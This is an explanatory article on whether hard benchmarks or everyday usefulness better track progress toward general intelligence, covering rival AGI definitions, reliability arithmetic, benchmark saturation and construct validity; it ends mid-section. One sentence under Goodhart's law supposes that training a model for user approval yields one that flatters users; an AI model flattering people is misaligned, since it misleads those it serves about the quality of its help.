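# Everyday Usefulness or Hard Benchmarks: Which Better Measures Progress Toward General Intelligence

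## What the dispute is about

People who forecast AI use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so anyone who wants to know how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to rely on indirect evidence. Most people look at either the best systems' scores on hard tests or how useful those systems are in ordinary work. In 2024 and 2025, the two gave very different impressions.

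Scores on hard benchmarks rose steeply in late 2024. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems written by mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI. When it appeared in November 2024, the best model solved about 2% of them. A month later, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved 25%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human specialists score about 70%, OpenAI's o1 had reached 78% in September, and the company reported 88% for o3. But few chatbot users have research problems in number theory to solve, and many users noticed little change over the same months.

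Steve Newman's late-2024 essay *AI is Racing Forward* describes two opposing views of AI progress. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated by eye from the rate of improvement that AGI might arrive by 2026 or 2027, though he thought a mild delay was most likely. Critics thought progress had plateaued and that core intelligence had hardly advanced since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They said that models still miscounted the r's in "strawberry" and that much of the models' writing was slop.

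### Benchmarks, proxies and "mundane utility"

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Its makers collect the tasks and decide what counts as a right answer. Testers then give each task to the model through software that may also provide tools or allow several attempts. They check answers against a key, run computer code to see whether it works, or have a person or a second model grade essays. The score is usually the share of tasks the model got right. OpenAI's 25% therefore means that o3 solved a quarter of the FrontierMath problems under the conditions OpenAI chose. With less time to reason, it might well have solved fewer.

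A hard benchmark is one on which the best systems score low when it is released, usually because its tasks need expert knowledge or new reasoning. Test makers have to keep writing new ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that the top systems often reach the ceiling of a leading benchmark within two years of its release.

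A score precisely measures performance on the tasks in a test, but forecasters want to know about something wider. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well across a range of tasks. To test for an ability, people must first decide what it is and then find representative exercises that require it, and they can make mistakes at either step. A test score is therefore a proxy, something people measure in place of what they want to know. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The bar exam has some construct validity as a test of legal skill in humans, but it may not have as much for a language model trained on many past exams.

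Everyday usefulness is the value people get from an AI system in ordinary tasks, such as drafting a letter or finding an error in a spreadsheet. Forum writers often call it "mundane utility", a phrase that recurs in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletters. It was already a section heading in *AI #1*, from February 2023, where Mowshowitz asked whether Microsoft's new Bing chatbot would change how people search the web. He liked that the chatbot kept track of earlier questions but disliked that users would have to verify everything it told them.

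By May 2024, in *AI #64*, Mowshowitz had split the heading into "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". Under the first, he relayed a story about a heart patient who gave ChatGPT his ECG and got the same reading as from his cardiologist, along with a plan to have AI write compliance documents for nuclear power plants. He also listed an airline that saved fuel with route-planning software, though he noted that the software was not a language model. Much of the second section was about people who had not kept up with AI, rather than software failures. They included a parent who thought AI-written school essays were nothing to worry about while the children were at school, and policy staff in Washington whose doubts often came from much weaker models. Everyday usefulness in this sense depends on the model, the product built around it and the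 user. Like benchmark performance, it is a proxy for general intelligence, and it has its own validity problems.

### Rival definitions of general intelligence

Which proxy looks better depends a good deal on what one takes general intelligence to be.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The definition takes into account the scope of tasks, the system's priors (what it knew about a task before it began), its experience (how much new and relevant information it took in while learning), and the difficulty of generalising from what it had met to what it now faces. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the more intelligent one started with less knowledge and needed fewer examples. On this view, a high level of skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Chollet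 therefore built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark of puzzles that require only the kind of knowledge humans are born with or pick up very early, with no language or facts about any culture.

This definition favours tests of how efficiently a program acquires skills, so one that drafts good contracts because it has read a million of them gets no credit. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the broad, ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That would be reason enough to take ARC seriously, but not to ignore everything else.

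The charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Evidence for AGI in this sense would come from the tasks that people do for pay. This only partly matches everyday usefulness, because a system could outperform most lawyers and sit unused, or save lawyers an hour a day without outperforming any of them. Still, the definition gives practical results more weight than any other in common use, and Sarma and colleagues adopt something close to it. OpenAI has since shifted its own emphasis from a future AGI towards the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which describes the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published that April.

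*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a third definition, which calls an AI generally intelligent if it can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human mental abilities based on more than a century of statistical work on test results. It scores two OpenAI models on ten broad abilities from the theory, each weighted at 10%.

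| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

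The total more than doubled in two years, but the rise was uneven. Ten of the thirty new points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Another thirteen came from mathematics and reasoning. Scores for three abilities did not change, and both models scored zero on one of them, the ability to keep learning from new experience and retain what they learn. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". The table is a year old and does not cover models released since.

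The figures also depend on more judgement than their precision suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues specified kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They accept that different graders may reach different totals, and they say that other weightings would be reasonable. They also warn against relying on the total, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile. Developers can partly make up for missing memory storage by feeding a model very long documents at every session, or by attaching a search tool, but Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds can make a system look more general than it is.

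They exclude economic value from the definition because the iPhone has generated billions in economic value without being intelligent. They leave measuring that value to others.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sorts definitions of AGI into families and assesses each. It rates the psychological family highly for its long record of test construction and its clear comparison group, the well-educated adult, but finds that the definition does not settle whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. OpenAI's charter settles this by requiring AGI to be "highly autonomous". A system that solved every problem it was given but never acted unprompted could reach 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues and still not meet the charter's definition.

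### Who trusts which measure

ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs Chollet's benchmark, is the plainest advocate of hard tests. In *ARC-AGI Series*, the page explaining its method, it grants that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal but calls it an incorrect measure of intelligence. It also claims that ARC-AGI is the only benchmark that measures progress toward general intelligence, which is a very strong claim for an organisation to make about its own benchmark. ARC Prize has little interest in tests made of doctoral-level problems, the sort on which o3 made its name. It looks instead for puzzles that people solve without effort and machines do not. People who agree that hard tests are the better guide can therefore still disagree about whether a jump in FrontierMath scores shows much progress.

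On the other side, OpenAI's charter makes performance at real work the standard, and Newman's *AI is Racing Forward* gives a reason for preferring it. Newman argues that people test AI on what is easy to test, which means tasks that need little outside context and have clear right answers. Those are also the easiest tasks to train a model on. His list of tasks that nobody could delegate to an AI in late 2024 included managing a room full of third-graders, writing a tightly plotted novel and sorting out an underperforming team. He compares AI to a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming and seems about to sweep the Games, but has never tried a sport with an opponent.

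Newman does not side with the critics who saw a plateau. He calls the choice between rapid progress and a distant AGI a false dichotomy, because AI can advance quickly and still have far to go. He also thought it would take a decade to find all the applications of the models that already existed. One reader objected, with some justification, that several of his examples depend more on access and permission than on intelligence. An AI cannot reminisce with your old friend, for instance, if nobody has shown it your letters. This matters when measuring AI by its uses, because a task can go undone for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

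Other researchers doubt that there is one quantity to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues lean this way in emphasizing the profile over the total. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers test models on batteries of benchmarks and treat the results as evidence for or against "general" intelligence, largely without reference to the study of human intelligence, where the term already had a definition. Psychologists based that definition on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor, written *g*, is what the tests have in common. Researchers can check whether the scores of AI systems correlate in the same way. If they do not, then neither a benchmark average nor a tally of satisfied users measures a single thing called general intelligence, and the question of which measures it better has no answer.

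### Why forecasters care

People often forecast when AGI will arrive by choosing a measure, plotting its past values and extending the line until it crosses some threshold. Test scores and practical results give different lines and have different thresholds.

Surveys of researchers show how far apart the resulting dates can lie. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers, carried out in 2023, in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116, sixty-nine years later. On the reading of Sarma and colleagues, the later date is for an event that requires economic deployment as well as capability. The two estimates had also moved at different speeds: since the previous survey, a year earlier, the first had come forward by 13 years and the second by 48. Changes in the wording of a question,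 with the definition held fixed, can shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years. (Language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report, with researchers directing, checking and revising it; the survey figures come from Katja Grace and colleagues.)

Agreement on a definition would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. They advise deciding in advance what would change one's mind, and give two examples of evidence that should unsettle anyone who assumes AGI is far off. One is a demonstration that AI systems can complete a software project of several weeks on their own, which a test could establish. The other is that AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research, which someone would have to establish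 by looking at how the laboratories work.

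## What usefulness and test scores can show in principle

### The case against everyday usefulness

The case against treating everyday usefulness as a measure of general intelligence has three premises:

1. Most everyday tasks are routine, and once a system does them well, a stronger system has little room to do them better.
2. Usefulness also depends on price, speed, interface and trust.
3. Narrow tools can be extremely useful.

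If all three are true, usefulness can stand still while general intelligence rises, and it can rise while general intelligence stands still.

If someone uses a chatbot only to tidy up emails and convert recipes from cups to grams, and last year's model did both without mistakes, this year's cannot do them noticeably better, whatever else it can do. But people hand over more tasks as systems become able to do them well enough. So anyone who wants to measure progress by everyday work should look at what people have newly begun to delegate, rather than how satisfied they are with the tasks they delegated two years ago.

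The point about routine tasks also depends on a definition of general intelligence that gives unfamiliar problems more weight than familiar ones. Chollet's definition does this by rewarding efficiency in learning new skills, but OpenAI's charter, with its standard of "most economically valuable work", does not. Much paid work is routine, and a system that could do all of that routine work would be a good part of the way to AGI in the charter's sense, even if it never solved a research problem.

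If a company halves the price of a model, more people will find it worth using, though its abilities have not changed. Speed also affects usefulness. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, point out that an AI system that spends six hours on a coding bug will probably be far less useful than one that takes a minute. They regard speed as partly a mental ability, because it depends on how a system approaches a problem, but they leave it out of their ten faculties of general intelligence because it also depends on hardware and the network. People may also leave a good model unused because an earlier one made things up. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, who named unreliability as a concern about AI more often than anything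 else. No common definition of general intelligence includes price, interface or reputation, so this objection to measuring it by usefulness holds under all of them.

The calculator is the standard example of a useful tool with no generality. It multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more accurately than any person but can't do much else. Google researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris therefore grade AI systems on generality as well as performance, on a scale from the calculator to superintelligence, according to *AGI Defined*, a summary of their paper.

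Spreadsheets are a harder case, because accountants, biologists and wedding planners all use them. But a wide range of uses isn't enough to make a program general. The user decides what the columns mean and which formulas to write, and the program only does the arithmetic. This suggests judging usefulness by how much of the thinking the user still has to do. An AI system that can take the request "find out why sales fell in March" and build the right spreadsheet has taken over work that spreadsheet programs leave to people. The calculator argument doesn't depend on a particular definition of general intelligence either, since every definition requires a wide range of tasks. But it only rules out crude measures of usefulness, such as money earned or hours saved.

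### Reliability: a worked example

A system can also become far more useful just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the system cannot recover from an error at any of them. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises its chance of completing the task from about 37% to about 90%.

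| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 6,931 steps |

Moving from the first row to the second would raise the score on a test of single steps by less than one point, but it would make a large difference to someone delegating a 100-step task. At a 37% success rate, most attempts fail and somebody has to redo them. At 90%, delegating makes sense wherever mistakes do little harm, even though the agent has not solved any new kind of problem.

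The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a system completes each step correctly with probability *p*, the longest task it can finish at a chosen success rate *s* is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. Users who need higher success rates can delegate only much shorter tasks. Someone who needs 99% of tasks to succeed can delegate one step to the agent in the first row and about ten to the agent in the second.

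Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a task that required almost no thought. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, nearly all got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models that reasoned before answering did far better. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may last longer, but adding more numbers would still be the same kind of problem.

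The experiment also showed that the steps are not independent. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason before answering were mostly unaffected. The simple calculation therefore overestimates how well some systems perform.

Whether a gain in reliability counts as progress depends heavily on the definition of general intelligence. Under Chollet's definition, an agent that makes fewer mistakes at a skill it already had has learned nothing new. The gain matters a great deal under the charter's definition, because an agent that finishes nine-tenths of its tasks might outperform a competent clerk, while one that finishes a third does not.

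### Is error repair part of intelligence?

The improvement in the reliability example could come from better error correction. People make mistakes too, and they get through long tasks partly by noticing and fixing them. Suppose an agent makes one error every hundred steps but repairs nine out of ten. Only one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting error, so the agent completes the 100-step task 90% of the time, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. Burnell and colleagues count metacognition, which includes monitoring and controlling one's own mental processes, among their ten faculties. On that view, a jump in success from 37% to 90% may be a gain in general intelligence if better repair produced it.

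Some evidence suggests that people are better at this than AI systems. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's data roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for every minute a task would take a human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15. At a constant failure rate, its 99% horizon would be less than a minute, about one-seventieth of the 50% figure. People's success fell off more slowly. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at twelve hours, but they still completed more than 20%. Ord suggested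 that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but noted that mixing stronger and weaker people in one sample could produce the same curve.

Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which agents became less likely to fail the further they got into a task. The failure rate still fell more steeply for people. Very high reliability remains hard to estimate, because two curves fit the data about equally well, but one gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the other.

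Agents repair some of their errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered unaided from 659 of 1,202 errors (55%) in OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, and from 66 of 201 (33%) in web tasks. At the higher rate, an agent with 99% success per step in the 100-step example would finish 64% of its tasks instead of 37%. On the same tasks, the newer of two Claude models had a recovery rate about 21 percentage points higher than the older one, so repair seems to improve in newer models.

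But the model may not always deserve the credit. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, success depends increasingly on the harness, the software around the model that catches failures, and less on the model itself. If a programmer wrote the check that spots an error, some of the intelligence was the programmer's. Burnell and colleagues would still evaluate the whole system, tools included, though they admit that by the same logic a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The survey also describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its own errors and the strongest model only 17%. This weakens the reply less than it seems to, because the strongest model got 94% of the problems right to begin with, and the few it missed were probably the hardest.

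Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as separate from capability. One of their measures, outcome consistency, gives the top score to an agent that always fails a task and zero to one that succeeds half the time. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This seems to count against the idea that reliability is part of general intelligence. But they also measure whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, which is close to what Burnell and colleagues mean by metacognition, so the disagreement is partly about how to classify the same ability. To interpret a gain in reliability, a forecaster would have to read records of agents at work and see whether the agents made fewer mistakes, corrected more of them, or just had better software around them.

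### The case against hard tests

Newman complains that people test AI on what is easy to test, and one reason they do is that benchmark answers have to be marked. Critics on AI forums have taken the complaint further. They argue that developers can improve most quickly what they can measure, so progress on benchmarks should run ahead of progress on everything else. A forecaster who extrapolates from benchmark scores and assumes that the rest of intelligence is improving at the same speed will then predict AGI too early. That assumption would be safe only if benchmark tasks were something like a random sample of what people do with their minds, and they clearly are not.

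Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, answers that people read too much into scores. A high score on GPQA Diamond shows that a model can answer self-contained, graduate-level science questions, but it can't show how much the model would help a working scientist. His colleague Tom Adamczewski is less comfortable. He says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than there were when models scored about 50%. He accepts that he was naive, but he suspects that real, long tasks are too complicated to fit into a benchmark and that test makers will keep running into this problem.

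The objection about marking is most serious for someone who accepts the charter's definition, because so much paid work has no answer key. It is much weaker against Chollet's approach. His puzzles have exact answers, and although they look nothing like work, they test what he means by intelligence if they require a system to learn something new from a few examples.

Another objection is that a test score may predict less about an AI than about a person. Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which people look at a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. People who do well at it also tend to do well in other things, including their careers. According to an argument made on AI forums in 2025, this correlation holds partly because people don't train for the test and evolution did not shape the human brain to pass it. Whatever makes someone good at the matrices also helps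 with other things. Developers, by contrast, can train a model on enormous numbers of exam questions and check after every change whether it has got better at them. The model may end up excellent at exams without the wider ability that an exam result indicates in a person.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the technical version. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, and its scores may mean nothing outside it. Nobody would use the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to assess small children. In the usual statistical model, the score on one test item is

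*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

where *ξ* is the ability the test is supposed to measure, *λ* is how strongly the item depends on that ability, *α* is a baseline and *ε* is noise. A comparison between two groups is fair only if the test works the same way in both, a condition known as measurement invariance. In this model, that means *α* and *λ* must not differ between the groups. Training on similar questions can raise *α* for a language model and leave *ξ* where it was, and anyone who then compares the model with people will mistake the head start for ability.

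The problem also affects comparisons between models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions will raise its average score, but as Sühr and colleagues say, it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become generally more intelligent.

Of the definitions in common use, the one from Hendrycks and colleagues is the most vulnerable to the forum argument that a correlation found in people may fail in models, because it takes its list of abilities from a theory of human test results. The argument does not show that the correlation has failed, and the theory might still describe AI systems well, but somebody has to check that it does. Test makers do not always make such checks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53% came with any evidence of construct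 validity.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Imagine a science benchmark that nobody has trained for. At first, models that are better at science score higher on it. Then companies begin to advertise their scores, and their engineers keep whichever changes raise them. Some of those changes improve the model's science, and others only help with questions in that format. The score can then become a worse measure of ability even if nobody cheats. This is to be expected under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which gives little credit for skill gained from training data.

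Goodhart's law also applies to usefulness. A company that trains a model to win users' approval may end up with one that flatters them.

Tests still have advantages that everyday experience lacks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares benchmarks with asking a model some questions and forming an impression. Such informal questioning is neither scalable nor very scientific, and other people can't repeat it as they can a public benchmark. Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks can be good at ranking models, even if the scores themselves mean little. But they add that rankings stay consistent across different tests only when the models have learned from the same data. Rival companies train on different data, so rankings of their models are less reliable.

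### What real work can reveal

Supporters of real use as a measure point to what tests leave out. At work, the person who sets a task often has only a vague idea of the result they want. Many of the relevant facts may be in old emails or known only to a colleague. The job can last for weeks, and early decisions can cause trouble later. The person deciding whether to pay for the result can then reject it for reasons no test author would have thought to write down.

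In 2025, forum writers supported this view by noting that models could already beat many professional programmers in coding contests and many scientists on exam questions, but could not take over those people's jobs for even a day. They concluded that the models lacked something other than exam skill, perhaps judgement about what matters in a messy situation, and that higher scores would not supply it.

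The argument shows that exam skill isn't enough for a job. But the other abilities a job needs may have improved as the scores rose, since training on hard problems might improve both. Burnham now finds coding agents useful, even on tasks that don't obviously resemble any benchmark, though he allows that companies may have been training them on many more kinds of task than outsiders can see. He still describes engineers as delegating and managing more of their work, rather than losing the whole profession to AI.

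Tests can reproduce some features of real work, such as its length. Adamczewski has been building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model receives a program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The best systems recreated a program whose original version had about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, though he calls the estimate extremely speculative. So AI systems can complete some long tasks, at least in software and when the goal is exact. An exact goal also makes errors easy to find, because the model can compare its program's behavior with the original's at any point. Real work often has no original to compare with, and unclear goals and missing context remain much harder to put into a test.

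Payment is good evidence that a system did something worth the price, although buyers may be slow to notice bad work. A faulty clause in a contract, for example, can go unnoticed for years. Because buyers also pay for calculators, payment is evidence of general intelligence only if we also know something about how varied the tasks were and how much help the system had.

Real work matters most under the charter's definition, which requires a system to do such work. It can also count as evidence under Chollet's definition. Every workplace has its own habits, files and unwritten rules, so a system that copes with a new one has probably learned something on the spot. But judging how efficiently it learned requires knowing how many similar workplaces its training data covered, and outsiders rarely know that.

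There is some evidence on whether exam skill and work skill are separate abilities, though it comes from benchmarks. Zhu analyzed the scores of 96 versions of recent models on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or long tasks with tools. After the analysis allowed for the fact that newer models do better at nearly everything, these four did not form a group of their own, as they should have if they measured something the others missed. Models that did well on academic questions generally did well on imitation work too. In a second check, several underlying factors predicted scores on the four slightly better than one general factor did, but only with some prediction methods. With others, the single factor predicted them better.

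This counts against a sharp division between being good at exams and being good at work. It cannot rule one out, because all twelve tests are benchmarks, including the four that imitate work. GDPval, one of those four, supplies a clear task and all the necessary documents, and Burnham stresses how unlike a real workplace that is. Sühr and colleagues also warn that benchmarks may correlate because they all reflect model size and the amount of training data, which may or may not be the same as intelligence. Settling the matter would require comparing models' test scores with their results in jobs where nobody had prepared the task for them.

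## What a saturated benchmark shows

### The ceiling effect

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer tell them apart. A formula from educational testing shows how this distorts the record of progress. Give every system an ability and every test a difficulty, as numbers on the same scale. The share of questions a system gets right is then

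success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

A system whose ability equals the test's difficulty gets half the questions right. Suppose an old model has an ability of 2 and a new one has an ability of 4. That same improvement raises the score from 98.2% to 99.8% on a test of difficulty −2, and from 12% to 50% on a test of difficulty 4.

| Ability | Score on the easy test (difficulty −2) | Score on the hard test (difficulty 4) |
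|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 99.97% | 88.1% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 98.2% |

Ability grows by the same amount from each row to the next, but the hard-test score rises by 10 points, then 38, 38 and 10. Someone would report explosive progress after seeing only the middle of that run, or a stall after seeing only the end. As long as people keep writing new tests, there will usually be one on which scores are rising quickly and several older ones on which they have leveled off, so people can find a graph to support either conclusion.

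Easy everyday tasks hide progress in the same way. Suppose somebody gives a chatbot fifty routine requests a week, all of difficulty −2. The old model fails at about one a week and the new one at about one every two months. The user may notice slightly fewer mistakes, and would be right to say that the new model is hardly more useful to them. The same upgrade takes a mathematician whose questions have difficulty 4 from one right answer in eight to one in two.

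Someone who chained the routine tasks together, as in the earlier reliability example, would see the gain much more clearly, because the old model would finish 16% of 100-step jobs and the new one 78%.

The data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* show that in March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems in arithmetic, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American high-school mathematics contest. On the contest problems, OpenAI's o1 reached 73% in December 2024 and GPT-5 reached 91% in August 2025. GSM8K scores could rise by at most eight points after GPT-4, so they would have shown almost none of this improvement.

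### When is a benchmark saturated?

Researchers long called benchmarks "saturated" without an agreed way to decide when the word applied. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposed a definition and applied it to 60 text-based benchmarks. They took most of these from the reports that large developers publish with their models and added some widely cited ones from the research literature.

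Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are alike but still low, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The definition does not depend on human performance, so a test on which all the models beat people is not saturated if their scores still differ clearly from one another.

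To put a number on this, they compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the gap that chance could produce. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are those two scores, written as fractions, and *m* is the effective number of questions, then

*SE* = √[ *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m* ]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*

saturation index = *e*^(−*R*²)

*SE* is the standard error of the difference, or how much the difference would vary by chance. When the top five scores are identical, *R* is zero and the index is 1. As the difference grows relative to *SE*, the index falls towards zero. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

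The effective number of questions is where the method becomes debatable. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the true counts the largest would have had tiny standard errors and would almost never have counted as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues therefore use the square root of the number of questions by default. Consider a hypothetical test of 198 questions on which the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 91%:

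| | Default (square root) | Full count |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions, *m* | 14.1 | 198 |
| Standard error of the difference | 9.9 points | 2.6 points |
| *R* | 0.30 | 1.14 |
| Saturation index | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Category | very high | low |

So the same five models on the same test can fall at opposite ends of the scale. Although the label in the second column is "low", its *R* of 1.14 is well short of the 1.96 that statisticians usually require before they call a difference real, so the test has not reliably separated the models in either column. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full count across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more robust than the headline figure of 29.

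The index can also be high when scores are low. If the best model scored 12% on those 198 questions and the fifth-best 11%, the default index would be 0.99, even though the test would be far from solved. The formula measures only how tightly the top models' scores cluster. Akhtar and colleagues treat the highest observed score as the ceiling, so the second half of their definition doesn't affect the calculation. Anyone who uses the index also needs to check the scores.

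Some of the paper's conclusions about what causes saturation go further than its data. It found no meaningful difference between benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones, and warned test makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a fairly large benefit from keeping questions private. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 43% among those released in the last two years to 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age was still one of the two most consistent predictors when the analysis considered several properties together. The other was size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly built into the formula, because more questions make the standard error smaller and so lower the index for any given gap in scores.

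### Why scores stop rising

The best models may bunch together near the top of a test because they have mastered the task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of mastery beyond the score itself. They took 100 questions from each of six datasets and gave nine models 24 versions of each question, with changes such as paraphrases, different examples in the prompt and stray characters. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Average scores explained 92% of the variation in consistency.

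On IMDB, an easy dataset that asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the models scored between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their mistakes had fallen at random across the versions, consistency would have been between 33% and 54%, so chance doesn't explain the result. For most reviews, the wording made no difference. This is decent evidence of mastery, but it is modest because a model can be consistently wrong, the changes to the wording were light, and the nine models did not include any closed commercial ones.

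In the same experiment, similarly high scores hid a large difference in consistency. Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

Faulty questions can also make scores plateau. If the answer key is wrong for 6% of the questions, a perfect system scores 94%, and improving systems will cluster just below that. A much higher score would be suspect, because the system would have to reproduce the key's mistakes. The remedy is to check the key on questions where the top models give the same answer and the key gives a different one.

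In other cases, the models really do differ but the test has too few questions to show it. On the hypothetical 198-question test, the three-point gap between 94% and 91% could easily be luck. If the two results are treated as independent, as in the index, a gap of that size would need about 590 questions to pass the usual statistical threshold. But when every question is easy for every model, adding more easy ones only gives a more precise estimate of a difference that hardly matters. Akhtar and colleagues recommend more questions, harder questions, and a separate score for each skill, since two models with the same average may fail at different things.

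Each of these explanations leads to a different forecast. If models have mastered the test, forecasters can learn nothing more from it and should move on. If the answer key is faulty, the models' true ability is higher than their score. If the test has too few questions, progress may be continuing at its old pace even though the graph is flat.

### A full score is not general intelligence

The Winograd schema is an old marker of general AI that machines have passed. It is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The piano would not go through the doorway because it was too wide." A reader knows that "it" means the piano, or the doorway if "wide" becomes "narrow". Grammar alone does not show which is meant, so the test seemed to require knowledge of how the world works, and for years computers did badly at it.

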